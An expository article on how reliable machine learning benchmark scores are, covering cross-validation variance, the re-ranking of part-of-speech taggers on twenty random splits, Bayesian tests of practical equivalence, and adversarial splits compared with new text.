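# Score variability across repeated data splits as a measure of how reliable benchmark results are

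## What is measured when a dataset is split many times

A machine learning benchmark consists of a dataset with known answers, a task, and a scoring rule. Researchers train a model on one part of the dataset, test it on the rest, and publish the test score. That score usually comes from a single split of the data, and another split would have given a different one. To find out how much the score could have differed, researchers can split the data many times, retraining and scoring the model each time. Statisticians have done this since at least the 1970s under the name of cross-validation.

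Suppose a dataset holds 5,000 emails, each marked as junk or not. A researcher trains a filter on 4,000 of them, picked at random, and it sorts 90.5% of the other 1,000 correctly. A colleague runs the same program on the same dataset with a different random 4,000 and gets 89.2%. Neither made a mistake, but they would reach opposite conclusions about whether the filter beats a rival that scores 90.0%.

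Each such division is a *split*. The *training part* holds the examples the model learns from, and the *test part* holds examples kept back for scoring. Many splits also have a *validation part*, which researchers use for tuning. They try several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep whichever does best on the validation examples. The *test fraction* is the share of the dataset in the test part, here 0.2.

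The score in the email example is *accuracy*, the share of test items that the system predicts correctly. When the items of interest are rare, or a system has to find stretches of text, researchers often prefer *F1*. It combines precision (the share of the system's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the true items that the system finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A system with precision 0.8 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of about 0.69.

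### Ways of splitting

Many datasets come with a *standard split*, which a research community has agreed to use because it seems fairest to train and test every method on the same examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accept this reasoning but point out that the real shared basis for comparing two methods is the population from which the examples came. A fixed test set is one sample of that population, and a noisy one if it is small.

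A *random split* assigns examples to the training and test parts by chance alone. A stratified random split also keeps the proportion of each class the same in both parts. An *adversarial split* deliberately makes the test part as different as possible from the training part, to measure how far performance falls on unfamiliar material.

Two methods are commonly used to produce many random splits. *k-fold cross-validation* divides the dataset into k equal parts and tests on each part once, after training on all the others. With k = 5, each example is used for testing once and for training four times. When k equals the number of examples, each test part is a single example, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. *Repeated random splitting*, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws each split independently. This lets a researcher choose any number of splits and any test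 fraction, whereas five folds always give five splits with a test fraction of 0.2.

Random splitting, however, uses the data unevenly. After five random splits with a test fraction of 0.2, an example has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about one in three, of never having been in a test set, while other examples have been in two or three. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, worked out how much variance this adds. To a first approximation, k-fold cross-validation has the lowest variance that any scheme can reach at its training size, and the excess variance of random splitting is inversely proportional to the number of splits. In their analysis, leave-one-out usually has the lowest variance of the k-fold family, contrary to the common belief that its heavily overlapping training sets make its scores especially variable. Metrics that compare pairs of examples are an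 exception, since ordinary k-fold only compares examples that share a fold.

The *bootstrap*, which is related to both schemes, draws a training set as large as the whole dataset but samples with replacement, so some examples appear several times. About 63% of the distinct examples end up in the training set, and the rest are used for testing.

### A trained model and a learning procedure

A test score can be used to estimate how good a trained model is, or how good the *learning procedure* that produced it from a training set is. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two hypothetical products. The first is a medical instrument that classifies blood cells. An expert labels a large collection of cells, a learning algorithm produces a classifier from them, and that one classifier goes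 into every machine, so the company needs to know how accurate it is. The second is an email program that learns to filter junk from whatever each user flags. Every user's filter will be trained on different data, so the company has to choose a learning algorithm, and testing a single trained filter isn't enough to make that choice.

Let R(g) be the average error of a trained model g on new examples from the population. A learning procedure F takes a training set D of size m and a *seed* s, the number that fixes the random choices within training, and returns a model F(D, s). The quality of the procedure at training size m is the average of R(F(D, s)) over all training sets of that size and all seeds. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call R(g) the risk and its average the expected risk, and they complain that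 people often propose confidence intervals without specifying which of the two they are for.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) includes tuning in F. This covers hyperparameter search, early stopping and checkpoint selection, provided that everything these steps use comes from the training side of the split (validation data counts as training data here). Someone who picks the setting with the best validation score will tend to be too optimistic about it. On this view, the effects of that optimism are part of what the procedure does, and comparisons between procedures that tune should include them.

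Repeated splitting measures a training procedure rather than a single model. Each split produces a new model, so an average over 20 splits describes 20 models, which may never be used. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio (1999) aim to estimate the performance of an algorithm, not of the particular decision function it yields on the data at hand. Somebody about to deploy one model needs a separate, sufficiently large test set that was not used in developing the model.

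Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the error of the deployed model less well than it estimates the average error over possible training sets. With normally distributed noise of constant size, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. For given inputs, the true error of the fitted model depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. The estimate therefore carries no information about whether this particular fit was lucky. The same holds when the data are split once into training and test sets and the model is then refitted on all the data.

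That theorem covers one kind of model, and for others the importance of the distinction depends on the learner. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, risk and expected risk are in many cases so close that a confidence interval for one also works for the other, but the gap can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests with many input features.

Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80% of the examples. A model trained on all of them will generally be somewhat better, so the average score tends to underestimate its performance. Applying the result to the full dataset requires assuming that performance changes smoothly with the amount of data. Dietterich notes that a researcher can check this assumption on smaller training sets but never at the full size. Comparing two procedures requires assuming that the difference in their performance changes slowly, which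 can fail if one is better with little data and the other with a lot.

### Where the spread comes from

A new random split changes several things at once, and the scores spread for all of these reasons together.

Each new split changes the test items. One test set contains a few more hard cases than another, so two models that are equally good over the whole population will rarely have equal scores on a particular thousand items. The training items change too, and some procedures are very sensitive to that. Adding or removing a few examples can give a decision tree a quite different shape. The random seed is another source of variation. In a neural network, it fixes the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and often random distortions of the inputs. Tuning also adds variation, since a search run twice may settle on different settings. Even a grid search, which has no random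 element, depends on an arbitrary choice of where the grid begins and how wide its steps are. Dietterich also lists wrong labels. If a fixed share of the test labels is wrong at random, no procedure can bring its measured error below that share.

Each source's share of the variability in scores differs from task to task, and Bouthillier and colleagues measured these shares for five deep-learning tasks. For stable methods such as linear regression, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues expect the finite test set to be the main source of variability.

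Deep learning researchers commonly keep one split and retrain with several seeds. Eve and colleagues divide the error of a test score into two parts. One part comes from which items happen to be in the test set, and any model trained on that split would share it. The other part changes from one training run to the next, and averaging over more seeds reduces only this part. If a procedure has no internal randomness, ten runs on a fixed split all give the same score.

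The contribution of the test items has a simple formula. Suppose a trained model has a true accuracy p, and its successes and failures on n test items are independent. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For an accuracy of 0.90 on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.09 / 1,000), or about 0.0095, so a 95% interval extends roughly 1.9 percentage points to either side. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 items. Many test sets are far smaller than 1,000 items. Eve and colleagues found that, among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples in total. A dataset of exactly 1,000 examples with a test fraction of 0.2 leaves 200 test items, which gives a standard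 error of about 0.021 at the same accuracy.

The formula covers only test-item noise for one fixed model, and it assumes independent errors. Errors on words from the same sentence, or images from the same patient, tend to occur together, which makes the true spread wider than the formula gives. The formula also doesn't apply to F1, which is not a plain average over items. In three classification tasks, however, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed reasonably well with the spread they got by drawing bootstrap samples and retraining, although retraining could have added much more variation. They concluded that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variance due to data sampling in those tasks.

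### What averaging can and cannot reduce

Scores from many splits can be used to compute two quantities that papers often confuse. The *split-to-split standard deviation* is the standard deviation of the individual scores. It describes how far a single split's score tends to lie from the average. Running more splits estimates it more precisely but does not make it smaller. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the average score, and it should fall as splits accumulate. A "±" after a published score may mean either, and with 20 splits the two can differ by a factor of two or of four and a half, depending on how one accounts for the data that the splits share.

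If the K scores were independent, the standard error would be the standard deviation divided by √K. They are not independent, because every split draws on the same examples. Write v for the variance of one split's score and c for the covariance between the scores of two splits. The average of K scores is their sum divided by K. The variance of the sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of splits, and dividing by K² gives

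variance of the average = v/K + (K − 1)c/K.

Nadeau and Bengio derived this for repeated random splitting. Rearranged, it reads c + (v − c)/K. As K grows the second term vanishes and c remains. (The covariance cannot be negative here, since a large enough K would then give the average a negative variance.)

The term c is the variance, from one dataset to another, of the average score over every possible split. For any one dataset, that average is a fixed number, unaffected by the luck of splitting, but a different 5,000 emails from the same population would give a different average. If the collection happens to contain unusually easy emails, all of its splits will tend to score high, and splitting it again can't reveal the problem. Only new data can reduce this component, which O'Connell and Speiser call sampling variance. They call the remainder split noise.

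A numerical estimate requires the *between-split correlation*, c/v. The usual approximation is the test fraction. Two random test parts of 1,000 emails out of 5,000 have about 200 emails in common, a fifth of each. If a model's success on an email depended only on that email and not on which others were in the training part, the correlation between the two scores would be exactly one fifth, which is the test fraction.

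Suppose single-split scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the test fraction is 0.2, and the correlation between scores from different splits is 0.2. The variance v is then 0.0004 and the covariance c is 0.00008. For 20 splits, the variance of the average is 0.0004/20 + 19 × 0.00008/20 = 0.000096, so the standard error is about 0.0098. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.02/√20, or about 0.0045.

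| Number of splits | Standard error at correlation 0.2 | Standard error if splits were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 0.0063 |
| 20 | 0.0098 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0020 |
| no limit | 0.0089 | 0 |

The floor of 0.0089 is what five independent splits would have achieved. On these assumptions, any number of splits of one dataset is at most as informative as five independent ones, and most of the benefit comes from the first few splits. With the same correlation of 0.2 and test-item noise of 0.0095 per score, the difference between two splits has a standard deviation of 0.012, so the 1.3-point gap between the two email scores is ordinary.

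Nadeau and Bengio describe their stand-in for the correlation as very naive. They expect it to work for procedures whose output changes little from one training set to another, such as simple parametric models, and to work badly for decision trees or for nearest-neighbour methods that use only a few neighbours. O'Connell and Speiser give a more exact condition. In large samples, the correlation matches the test fraction, to a first approximation, when training minimises the same loss that the benchmark reports, as when a researcher fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood and scores it by log-loss. Most classifiers are trained on one loss and scored by another measure, such as accuracy, so the stand-in may be too high or too low. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, with a smoothing method scored by the squared error of its predicted probabilities, the effects of retraining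 made up 45% of the first-order variance, all of which is left out by a formula that treats the model as fixed. Where models differ a lot from one training set to the next, further splits can also keep improving precision for longer than the table suggests. Eve and colleagues express this as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give the same precision.

A researcher with only one dataset also cannot observe v directly. Nadeau and Bengio showed that the sample variance of the scores over repeated splits estimates v − c, because the choice of dataset shifts all the scores together and so does not add to their spread. In the worked example, the researcher would see a split-to-split standard deviation of about 0.018 instead of 0.020, and dividing it by √20 would give 0.0040.

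The figure of 0.0040 correctly measures only how closely 20 splits estimate the average over all possible splits of *these* examples. The spread over splits is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a published ranking would survive another shuffle of the same dataset. But claims about a learning procedure normally concern new data of the same kind, and for those the standard error is 0.0098. Repeating five-fold cross-validation a hundred times and reporting the spread of the hundred averages understates that uncertainty even more, because averaging has already removed most of the split noise and the spread still omits the sampling variance.

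No calculation can recover the missing part from the scores alone. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general unbiased estimate of the variance exists for repeated random splitting, and Bengio and Grandvalet proved the same for k-fold in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. Any standard error therefore rests on some assumption about the correlation. With k-fold, researchers usually pool the errors on all the examples and treat them as independent. Bates and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 90 examples and 1,000 input features, using a penalised logistic regression. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

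The same analysis applies to a *paired difference*, the score of model A minus the score of model B on the same split. The variance of its average over K splits has the same form, with v and c now the variance and covariance of the differences. Hard test items lower both models' scores, and these effects partly cancel in the difference, so v is often much smaller than for either model alone. The variance of the average still cannot fall below c, however large K is, and the corrected resampled t-test is one way to allow for this covariance.

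## Part-of-speech taggers ranked again on twenty random splits

A part-of-speech tagger labels each token in a text (a word or punctuation mark) as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. Since 2002, researchers have commonly compared English taggers on one standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained several record-setting taggers on that split and then on twenty random splits of the same articles to see whether the published ranking held.

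Gorman and Bedrick had two reasons for doubt. First, few papers in the field tested whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. Second, when researchers work for years on a single test set and mostly publish systems that beat the record, some of those systems will win because they happen to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick expected this to be worst on tasks where scores are already near the maximum, because a new system is then less likely to be truly better than the old one.

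### Six taggers on the standard split

The articles belong to the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus. The standard split takes the corpus's numbered sections in order, with 00–18 for training, 19–21 for validation and 22–24 for testing, or roughly 80%, 10% and 10%. The test part has 5,462 sentences and 129,654 tokens. Gorman and Bedrick also used OntoNotes, in which one experienced annotator retagged a large subset of the same articles. Its test part has 98,277 tokens.

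They chose nine taggers from a public list of state-of-the-art systems, all with software and data that were still available. Three (SVMTool, MElt and Morče/COMPOST) failed to compile or run. The other six were published between 2000 and 2018.

| Tagger | Type of model | Published accuracy | Penn Treebank, retrained | OntoNotes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | hidden Markov model | 96.46% | 96.46% | 96.22% |
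| Collins (2002) | linear | 97.11% | 97.14% | 96.79% |
| LAPOS (2011) | linear, with lookahead | 97.22% | 97.22% | 97.09% |
| Stanford (2011) | log-linear, bidirectional | 97.32% | 97.35% | 97.14% |
| NLP4J (2016) | linear | 97.64% | 97.42% | 97.42% |
| Flair (2018) | neural network | 97.85% | 97.74% | 97.90% |

The retrained taggers ranked in the same order as in the published results. On the Penn Treebank, the order also held when Gorman and Bedrick scored only words absent from the training set, or when they measured the percentage of sentences tagged without error (47.7% for TnT, 61.1% for Flair).

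### McNemar's test

Some gaps in the table are very small. Stanford beat LAPOS by 0.13 percentage points on the Penn Treebank, or about 170 tokens out of 129,654. The 95% confidence intervals of the two accuracies overlap (97.13–97.31% for LAPOS, 97.26–97.44% for Stanford), but the difference could still be statistically significant. Both taggers worked on the same tokens, so much of the noise in the two scores cancels out in the paired difference.

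McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores every token that both taggers get right or both get wrong, and counts only the disagreements. Let a be the number of tokens that only the first tagger gets right, and b the number that only the second gets right. If the two taggers are equally accurate over the whole population of text, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and a follows a binomial distribution with a + b tosses. For large counts one can use the statistic

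z = (a − b) / √(a + b),

which is then close to a standard normal variable. Suppose that Stanford and LAPOS disagreed in this way on 4,000 tokens, with Stanford right on 2,085 and LAPOS on 1,915. Then z = 170/√4,000, or about 2.7, and a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant if it is below 5%.

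Gorman and Bedrick used a variant of the McNemar test known as mid-p. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain it with a study of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Eight children changed status, seven for the worse and one for the better. The exact test adds the chances of a one-to-seven and a nought-to-eight outcome, which gives 9/256, and doubles the result to allow for either direction, so p = 0.070. The exact test tends to be too cautious with so few changes, because the possible p-values are far apart. The mid-p version counts only half the chance of the outcome that actually occurred, which lowers p to 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each test would give a false alarm at a 5% threshold in 9,595 scenarios. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact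 test's was often below 3%. With thousands of disagreements, as in tagging, the two versions give almost the same p-value.

On the standard split of the Penn Treebank, every pair of taggers differed significantly. On OntoNotes, every pair did except LAPOS and Stanford (p = 0.137).

These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because McNemar's test treats tokens as independent. Gorman and Bedrick found that taggers disagree most on headlines, where capital letters make ordinary words look like names. In "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", LAPOS labelled the first five words as proper nouns, and Stanford made that mistake only with "Chicken". This one headline contributes four disagreements in Stanford's favour, which the test counts as four independent results. The test also compares only these two trained taggers, so it can't show whether Stanford would still win after training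 on other articles.

### Twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick then randomly split the sentences of each corpus 80-10-10 twenty times and retrained all six taggers on every split. They applied McNemar's test within each split, and running many tests makes false positives more likely. With twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so for twenty tests each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because the splits share sentences.

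The next table shows how far each tagger led the one ranked just below it on the standard split, and in how many random splits it was still significantly better after the correction.

| Pair (higher-ranked tagger second) | Penn Treebank: lead on standard split, points | Penn Treebank: significant on random splits | OntoNotes: lead on standard split, points | OntoNotes: significant on random splits |
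|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 0.57 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking was reproduced on the random splits. The exception was Stanford's win over LAPOS, which Gorman and Bedrick took as a sign that Stanford was overfitted to the standard split and was not a real improvement. The size of a lead on the standard split was a poor predictor of whether it would be reproduced. On the Penn Treebank, LAPOS's 0.08-point lead over Collins was significant in all twenty random splits, while Stanford's larger lead over LAPOS was significant in only one.

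The overfitting verdict has stronger support on OntoNotes than on the Penn Treebank. On the Penn Treebank, Stanford had the lower accuracy in only two of the twenty splits. It usually still led, but by too little to pass the corrected threshold, which is much stricter than the one used on the standard split. In the invented example above, p = 0.007 would pass at 0.05 and fail at 0.0025. So part of the contrast between "significant" and "1 of 20" may come from the change of threshold. On OntoNotes the ranking usually reversed, with Stanford doing worse than LAPOS in 14 of the 20 splits.

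The "1 of 20" result also can't be read as the probability that Stanford is better. The number of significant results depends on the size of the test set as well as on the taggers, and combining the twenty splits into one result would require correcting for the data they share. Gorman and Bedrick call their count a coarse estimate of how often one system would significantly outperform another on random splits of similar size. They recommend it as an addition to the usual evaluation, and they admit that retraining Flair so many times took more computing power than many researchers had.

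### From significance to practical equivalence

When a significance test fails to find a difference, the two systems may be equally good, or the test may have been too weak. To tell these cases apart, Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, analysed the same six taggers with a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. They ran ten-fold cross-validation twenty times, with 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. This gave 200 scores for each tagger on each corpus.

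For every pair of taggers they fed the 200 paired differences from each corpus into a hierarchical model, which Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, had devised for comparisons over many datasets. It has two levels:

- Within corpus i, the differences vary around a true mean difference δᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ, and any two of them have the same correlation ρ.
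- The means δᵢ themselves vary from corpus to corpus around an overall mean δ₀. They follow a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped but allows for the occasional corpus far from the rest.

Corani and colleagues set ρ to 1/k for k-fold cross-validation, or 0.1 with ten folds. This is the fraction of the data held out for testing, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed as a stand-in for ρ.

The analyst also has to choose a *zone of practical equivalence*, a range of differences around zero that are too small to matter. To fit the model, the analyst draws many plausible sets of parameter values, 50,000 in this study. For each draw, the analyst calculates the probability that the difference on an unseen corpus would fall below, inside or above the zone, and assigns the draw to the most likely of the three. The reported probability of each outcome is the share of draws assigned to it.

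| Pair | First tagger better | Practically equivalent | Second tagger better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.829 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.116 | 0.617 | 0.267 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.099 | 0.822 | 0.079 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.206 | 0.122 | 0.672 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.150 | 0.055 | 0.795 |

For token accuracy, LAPOS and Stanford were practically equivalent with a probability of 82%, and the remaining 18% was split almost evenly between one or the other being better. This agrees with the random splits and adds positive evidence that the difference is negligible. Collins and LAPOS were also probably equivalent, although LAPOS had won significantly in all twenty random splits of the Penn Treebank. Its advantage over Collins was therefore consistent but probably too small to matter. On words that did not appear in the training data, Stanford was better than LAPOS with a probability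 of 77%.

The 82% is the share of draws in which a negligible difference between the two taggers is the most likely of the three outcomes, not the chance that the next corpus will show a negligible difference. A draw that gives a negligible difference a 67% chance, and the other two outcomes 5% and 28%, counts entirely towards equivalence, so the reported figure can be well above the average chance of a negligible difference.

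The model also has only two corpora for estimating how much differences between taggers vary across corpora, whereas Corani and colleagues tried it on 54 datasets. The two corpora overlap, since the OntoNotes articles are also in the Penn Treebank. Flair beat TnT by 1.28 points on one standard split and by 1.68 on the other, yet the model gives TnT a 16% probability of being the better tagger. Testing on other corpora could reduce that doubt, but more cross-validation runs on the same articles would do little.

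### How wide the zone should be

Szymański and Gorman based the zone on the confidence intervals in the earlier study. For token accuracy, it extends about 0.18 points either side of zero, so two taggers count as equivalent if the number of tokens they tag correctly differs by fewer than 210 in a Penn Treebank test fold of about 117,000. LAPOS's confidence interval on the standard split is 0.18 points wide from end to end. Stanford's lead of 0.13 points on that split falls inside the zone, but would fall outside one that extended only 0.1 points either side of zero.

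Whether the two taggers count as equivalent therefore depends at least partly on the width of the zone. As the zone narrows towards zero, the probability of equivalence must also fall to zero, because two taggers never have exactly the same accuracy. Szymański and Gorman used only one width for token accuracy, so we don't know how quickly the probability would fall from 82%.

A wider zone would change the other conclusions. Corani and colleagues suggest one percentage point either side as a default for comparing classifiers. With that zone, only one of the fifteen pairs, TnT and Flair, would be clearly different on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, and almost all the progress of eighteen years would count as negligible. One point is a small difference for a classifier with 80% accuracy, but for taggers with an error rate below 3%, it is more than a third of the remaining errors.

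Corani and colleagues say that no width is uniquely correct, and they advise researchers who are unsure to show results for several. When they compared two versions of a decision tree on 54 datasets, the probability of equivalence was 1.00 and remained 1.00 when they halved the zone. In a conventional test on the same data, one version was significantly better because it did better on most datasets, though only by tiny margins. Other conclusions depend more on the width. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) varied the zone in nine conditions of an evaluation of language models. At 0.005 either side, only one condition counted as equivalent and most were undecided. The number counted as equivalent rose to three at 0.01, five at 0.02, eight at 0.05 and all nine at 0.20. No width produced a verdict that the models differed.

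A confidence interval is also an odd basis for the zone's width. The interval shrinks as the test set grows, so a corpus four times as large would have halved the zone, even though a difference of 0.13 points would matter just as much to users. Szymański and Gorman used this rule to keep their results comparable with the earlier study, and they advise others against it. They would rather base the width on how much human annotators disagree, or on how many tagging errors a later processing step can tolerate before its results get worse. Either width can be set before seeing any scores, which removes the temptation to pick one that produces the desired result.

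### Hard splits and new text

Both studies compare taggers only on *Wall Street Journal* articles, no matter how often they shuffle them. In *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) argued that what matters is how well a system performs on the text its users will give it, and that random splits overestimate this. Gorman and Bedrick had already found slightly higher accuracy on their random splits than on the standard one, and they thought this came from splitting by sentence. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and only once in the test part. Splitting by sentence spreads such an article over both parts, so many of its unusual words in the test part also appear in training.

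Søgaard and colleagues scored models on seven tasks: part-of-speech tagging, writing headlines, estimating translation quality, predicting emojis, classifying news, and two probing tasks, which measure what information a language model's representation of a sentence contains. Wherever possible, they used five kinds of test data: the standard split, random splits, a split by length, adversarial splits, and newly sampled text of a similar kind. The split by length put roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set, so every test sentence was longer than any training sentence.

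They built the adversarial splits with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how different two distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Suppose every training sentence has 10 words, while half the test sentences have 10 and half have 30. Half the earth must move 20 words along the scale, so the distance is 10. If all the test sentences had 30 words, it would be 20. A random split leaves the training and test sets almost alike, so the distance is close to zero.

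An adversarial split should make this distance as large as possible. Finding the best division exactly is infeasible for a large dataset, so Søgaard and colleagues used an approximation:

1. Compute Wasserstein distances between individual examples and store them in a ball tree, a data structure of nested groups that makes it quick to find an example's nearest neighbours.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre of the test part.
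3. Put its k nearest neighbours in the test part, where k is the desired size, and use everything else for training and validation.
4. Repeat with other random centres, and average the scores.

The test part is then a compact region of the data that the model did not see in training. *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice* (ljvmiranda921, 2022) reports a re-run on three datasets for finding names in text. One such test region was full of currencies, dates and sports scores in odd layouts, possibly because the method compared examples by their word counts. F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 on one dataset and from 0.46 to 0.31 on another, but only from 0.86 to 0.85 on the third.

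For most tasks, Søgaard and colleagues reported error reduction, the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model avoids. If the model scores p and the baseline scores b, error reduction is (p − b)/(1 − b). A value of 1 means a perfect score, and 0 means the model did no better than the baseline. The baseline was random guessing for most tasks and copying the input sentence for the headline task.

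| Task | Standard | Random | By length | Adversarial | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: word order | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
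| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new text in all seven tasks. The gap was largest in the word-order task, where a classifier has to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The classifier avoided 80.8% of the baseline's errors on random splits and 45.0% on new text. If the baseline guesses correctly half the time, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 73%.

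Adversarial splits came closest to the new-text results on average, but they overestimated scores on four tasks and underestimated them on the other three. The mean squared gap from the new-text results was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The word-order task accounts for more than half of each figure, so the averages are a poor guide to the other six tasks. For emojis and news, models scored higher on the longest texts than on random ones, so splitting by length does not always make a test harder.

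The argument depends on whether users could fairly expect the system to handle the new text. For tagging, the new text came from the Xinhua news agency. Søgaard and colleagues measured how different it was by training a simple classifier to tell samples apart by their common words. The classifier could distinguish the Penn Treebank's validation part from its test part with 64% accuracy, and from the Xinhua text with 69%, so the Xinhua text differed from the validation part only slightly more than the test part did. For the probing tasks, the training data came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new text from a Gutenberg corpus, and it is more debatable whether those count as the same kind of text.

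The age of the training data alone can have a large effect on scores. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline model on news from 1994–1998 and another on news from 1999–2003, and tested both on news from 2004. On a measure of word overlap with the real headlines, the model with older data scored 0.346 and the one with newer data 0.413. Copying the input sentence scored 0.302. The gap between the models arose partly because news agencies had largely switched from "U.S." to "US". A model trained on a random half of all ten years scored 0.409, almost as well as the one with the newest data. Mixing the years hides the drift, as does a random split that puts every year in both the training and test sets.

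### What adversarial splits can replace

Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets. Where that is impossible, they prefer several biased or adversarial splits to several random ones. However, an adversarial test set differs from the training set in whatever way the chosen distance measures, which may be unrelated to how future text will differ.

Larson and Shah (2026) present *Splytters*, a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset. On a dataset of film reviews, one method produced training and test sets so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, yet the tested model's accuracy didn't fall. The method had separated short sentences from long ones, averaging 7 and 15 words, and the model was about equally good at both. Another adversarial method cut accuracy on the same dataset by 29 points. Larson and Shah warn that with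 so many methods, it is easy to pick a split that makes a model look bad or good, and they recommend always reporting a random split as well.

An adversarial score is also hard to use as a forecast because the split removes a whole region of the data from training, so the tested model has never seen such examples. A developer about to release a system would train it on all the data, including that region.

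The new-text results nevertheless show a limit of all the random-split analysis in the first half of this exchange. If a tagger benefits from some peculiarity of *Wall Street Journal* prose, it will benefit in every random split, so agreement among any number of splits is evidence only about *Wall Street Journal* articles. A larger standard error doesn't fix this, because it still describes only variation among samples from the same population, and Xinhua dispatches come from a different one. Szymański and Gorman had written that their estimates hold only if their corpora are a representative sample of a coherent population. Søgaard and colleagues replied that their own results show how far off that assumption is.

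### Scores and rankings

Most of Søgaard and colleagues' evidence, however, concerns how high a single model will score, while Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know which of two taggers is better. Scores from random splits can be far off and still rank the taggers correctly. For example, if both taggers lose three points on new text, the better one still scores higher.

Søgaard and colleagues do give one case in which the order changed, between a neural tagger with a conditional random field (CRF) as its last layer and the same tagger without it. A CRF chooses the tags of a sentence jointly, taking account of which tags tend to follow one another. On random splits, the tagger scored 0.962 with the CRF and 0.952 without it. On the Xinhua text, it scored 0.927 with the CRF and 0.930 without it, and the difference was significant. A plausible explanation is that the CRF had learned tag sequences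 typical of the *Wall Street Journal*, though the experiment does not test this.

This shows that a ranking from random splits can fail on new text, but the evidence is one pair of systems and one new sample. The other six tasks had only one model each, as Liu and Dorr (2024) point out in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, so they had no rankings that could change. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) tested more directly whether rankings hold when the data changes. It ranked models on samples of two language benchmarks while varying the mix of examples, for instance by including more that were hard or noisily labelled. These changes affected rankings less than they affected absolute scores, but difficulty and label noise still reordered the models in some samples.

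Even for estimating scores, an adversarial split is not generally better, because it can give scores that are too low when the new text resembles the old. For ranking models, the evidence so far slightly favours random splits. In Liu and Dorr's later experiments on nineteen languages, rankings from random splits held on new words a little more often than rankings from adversarial splits.

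## Four model architectures compared by standard deviation in nineteen languages

Gorman and Bedrick's taggers learned from around a million tokens of annotated English. Most languages have far less annotated data, and a researcher may have only a list of one or two thousand words that linguists have analysed by hand. The training and test sets are then both small, so scores vary more between splits. Liu and Dorr studied this variation in *morphological segmentation*, the task of cutting words into morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts (avocado + s). They trained four architectures on many splits in nineteen languages and compared the scores' standard deviations as well as their averages.

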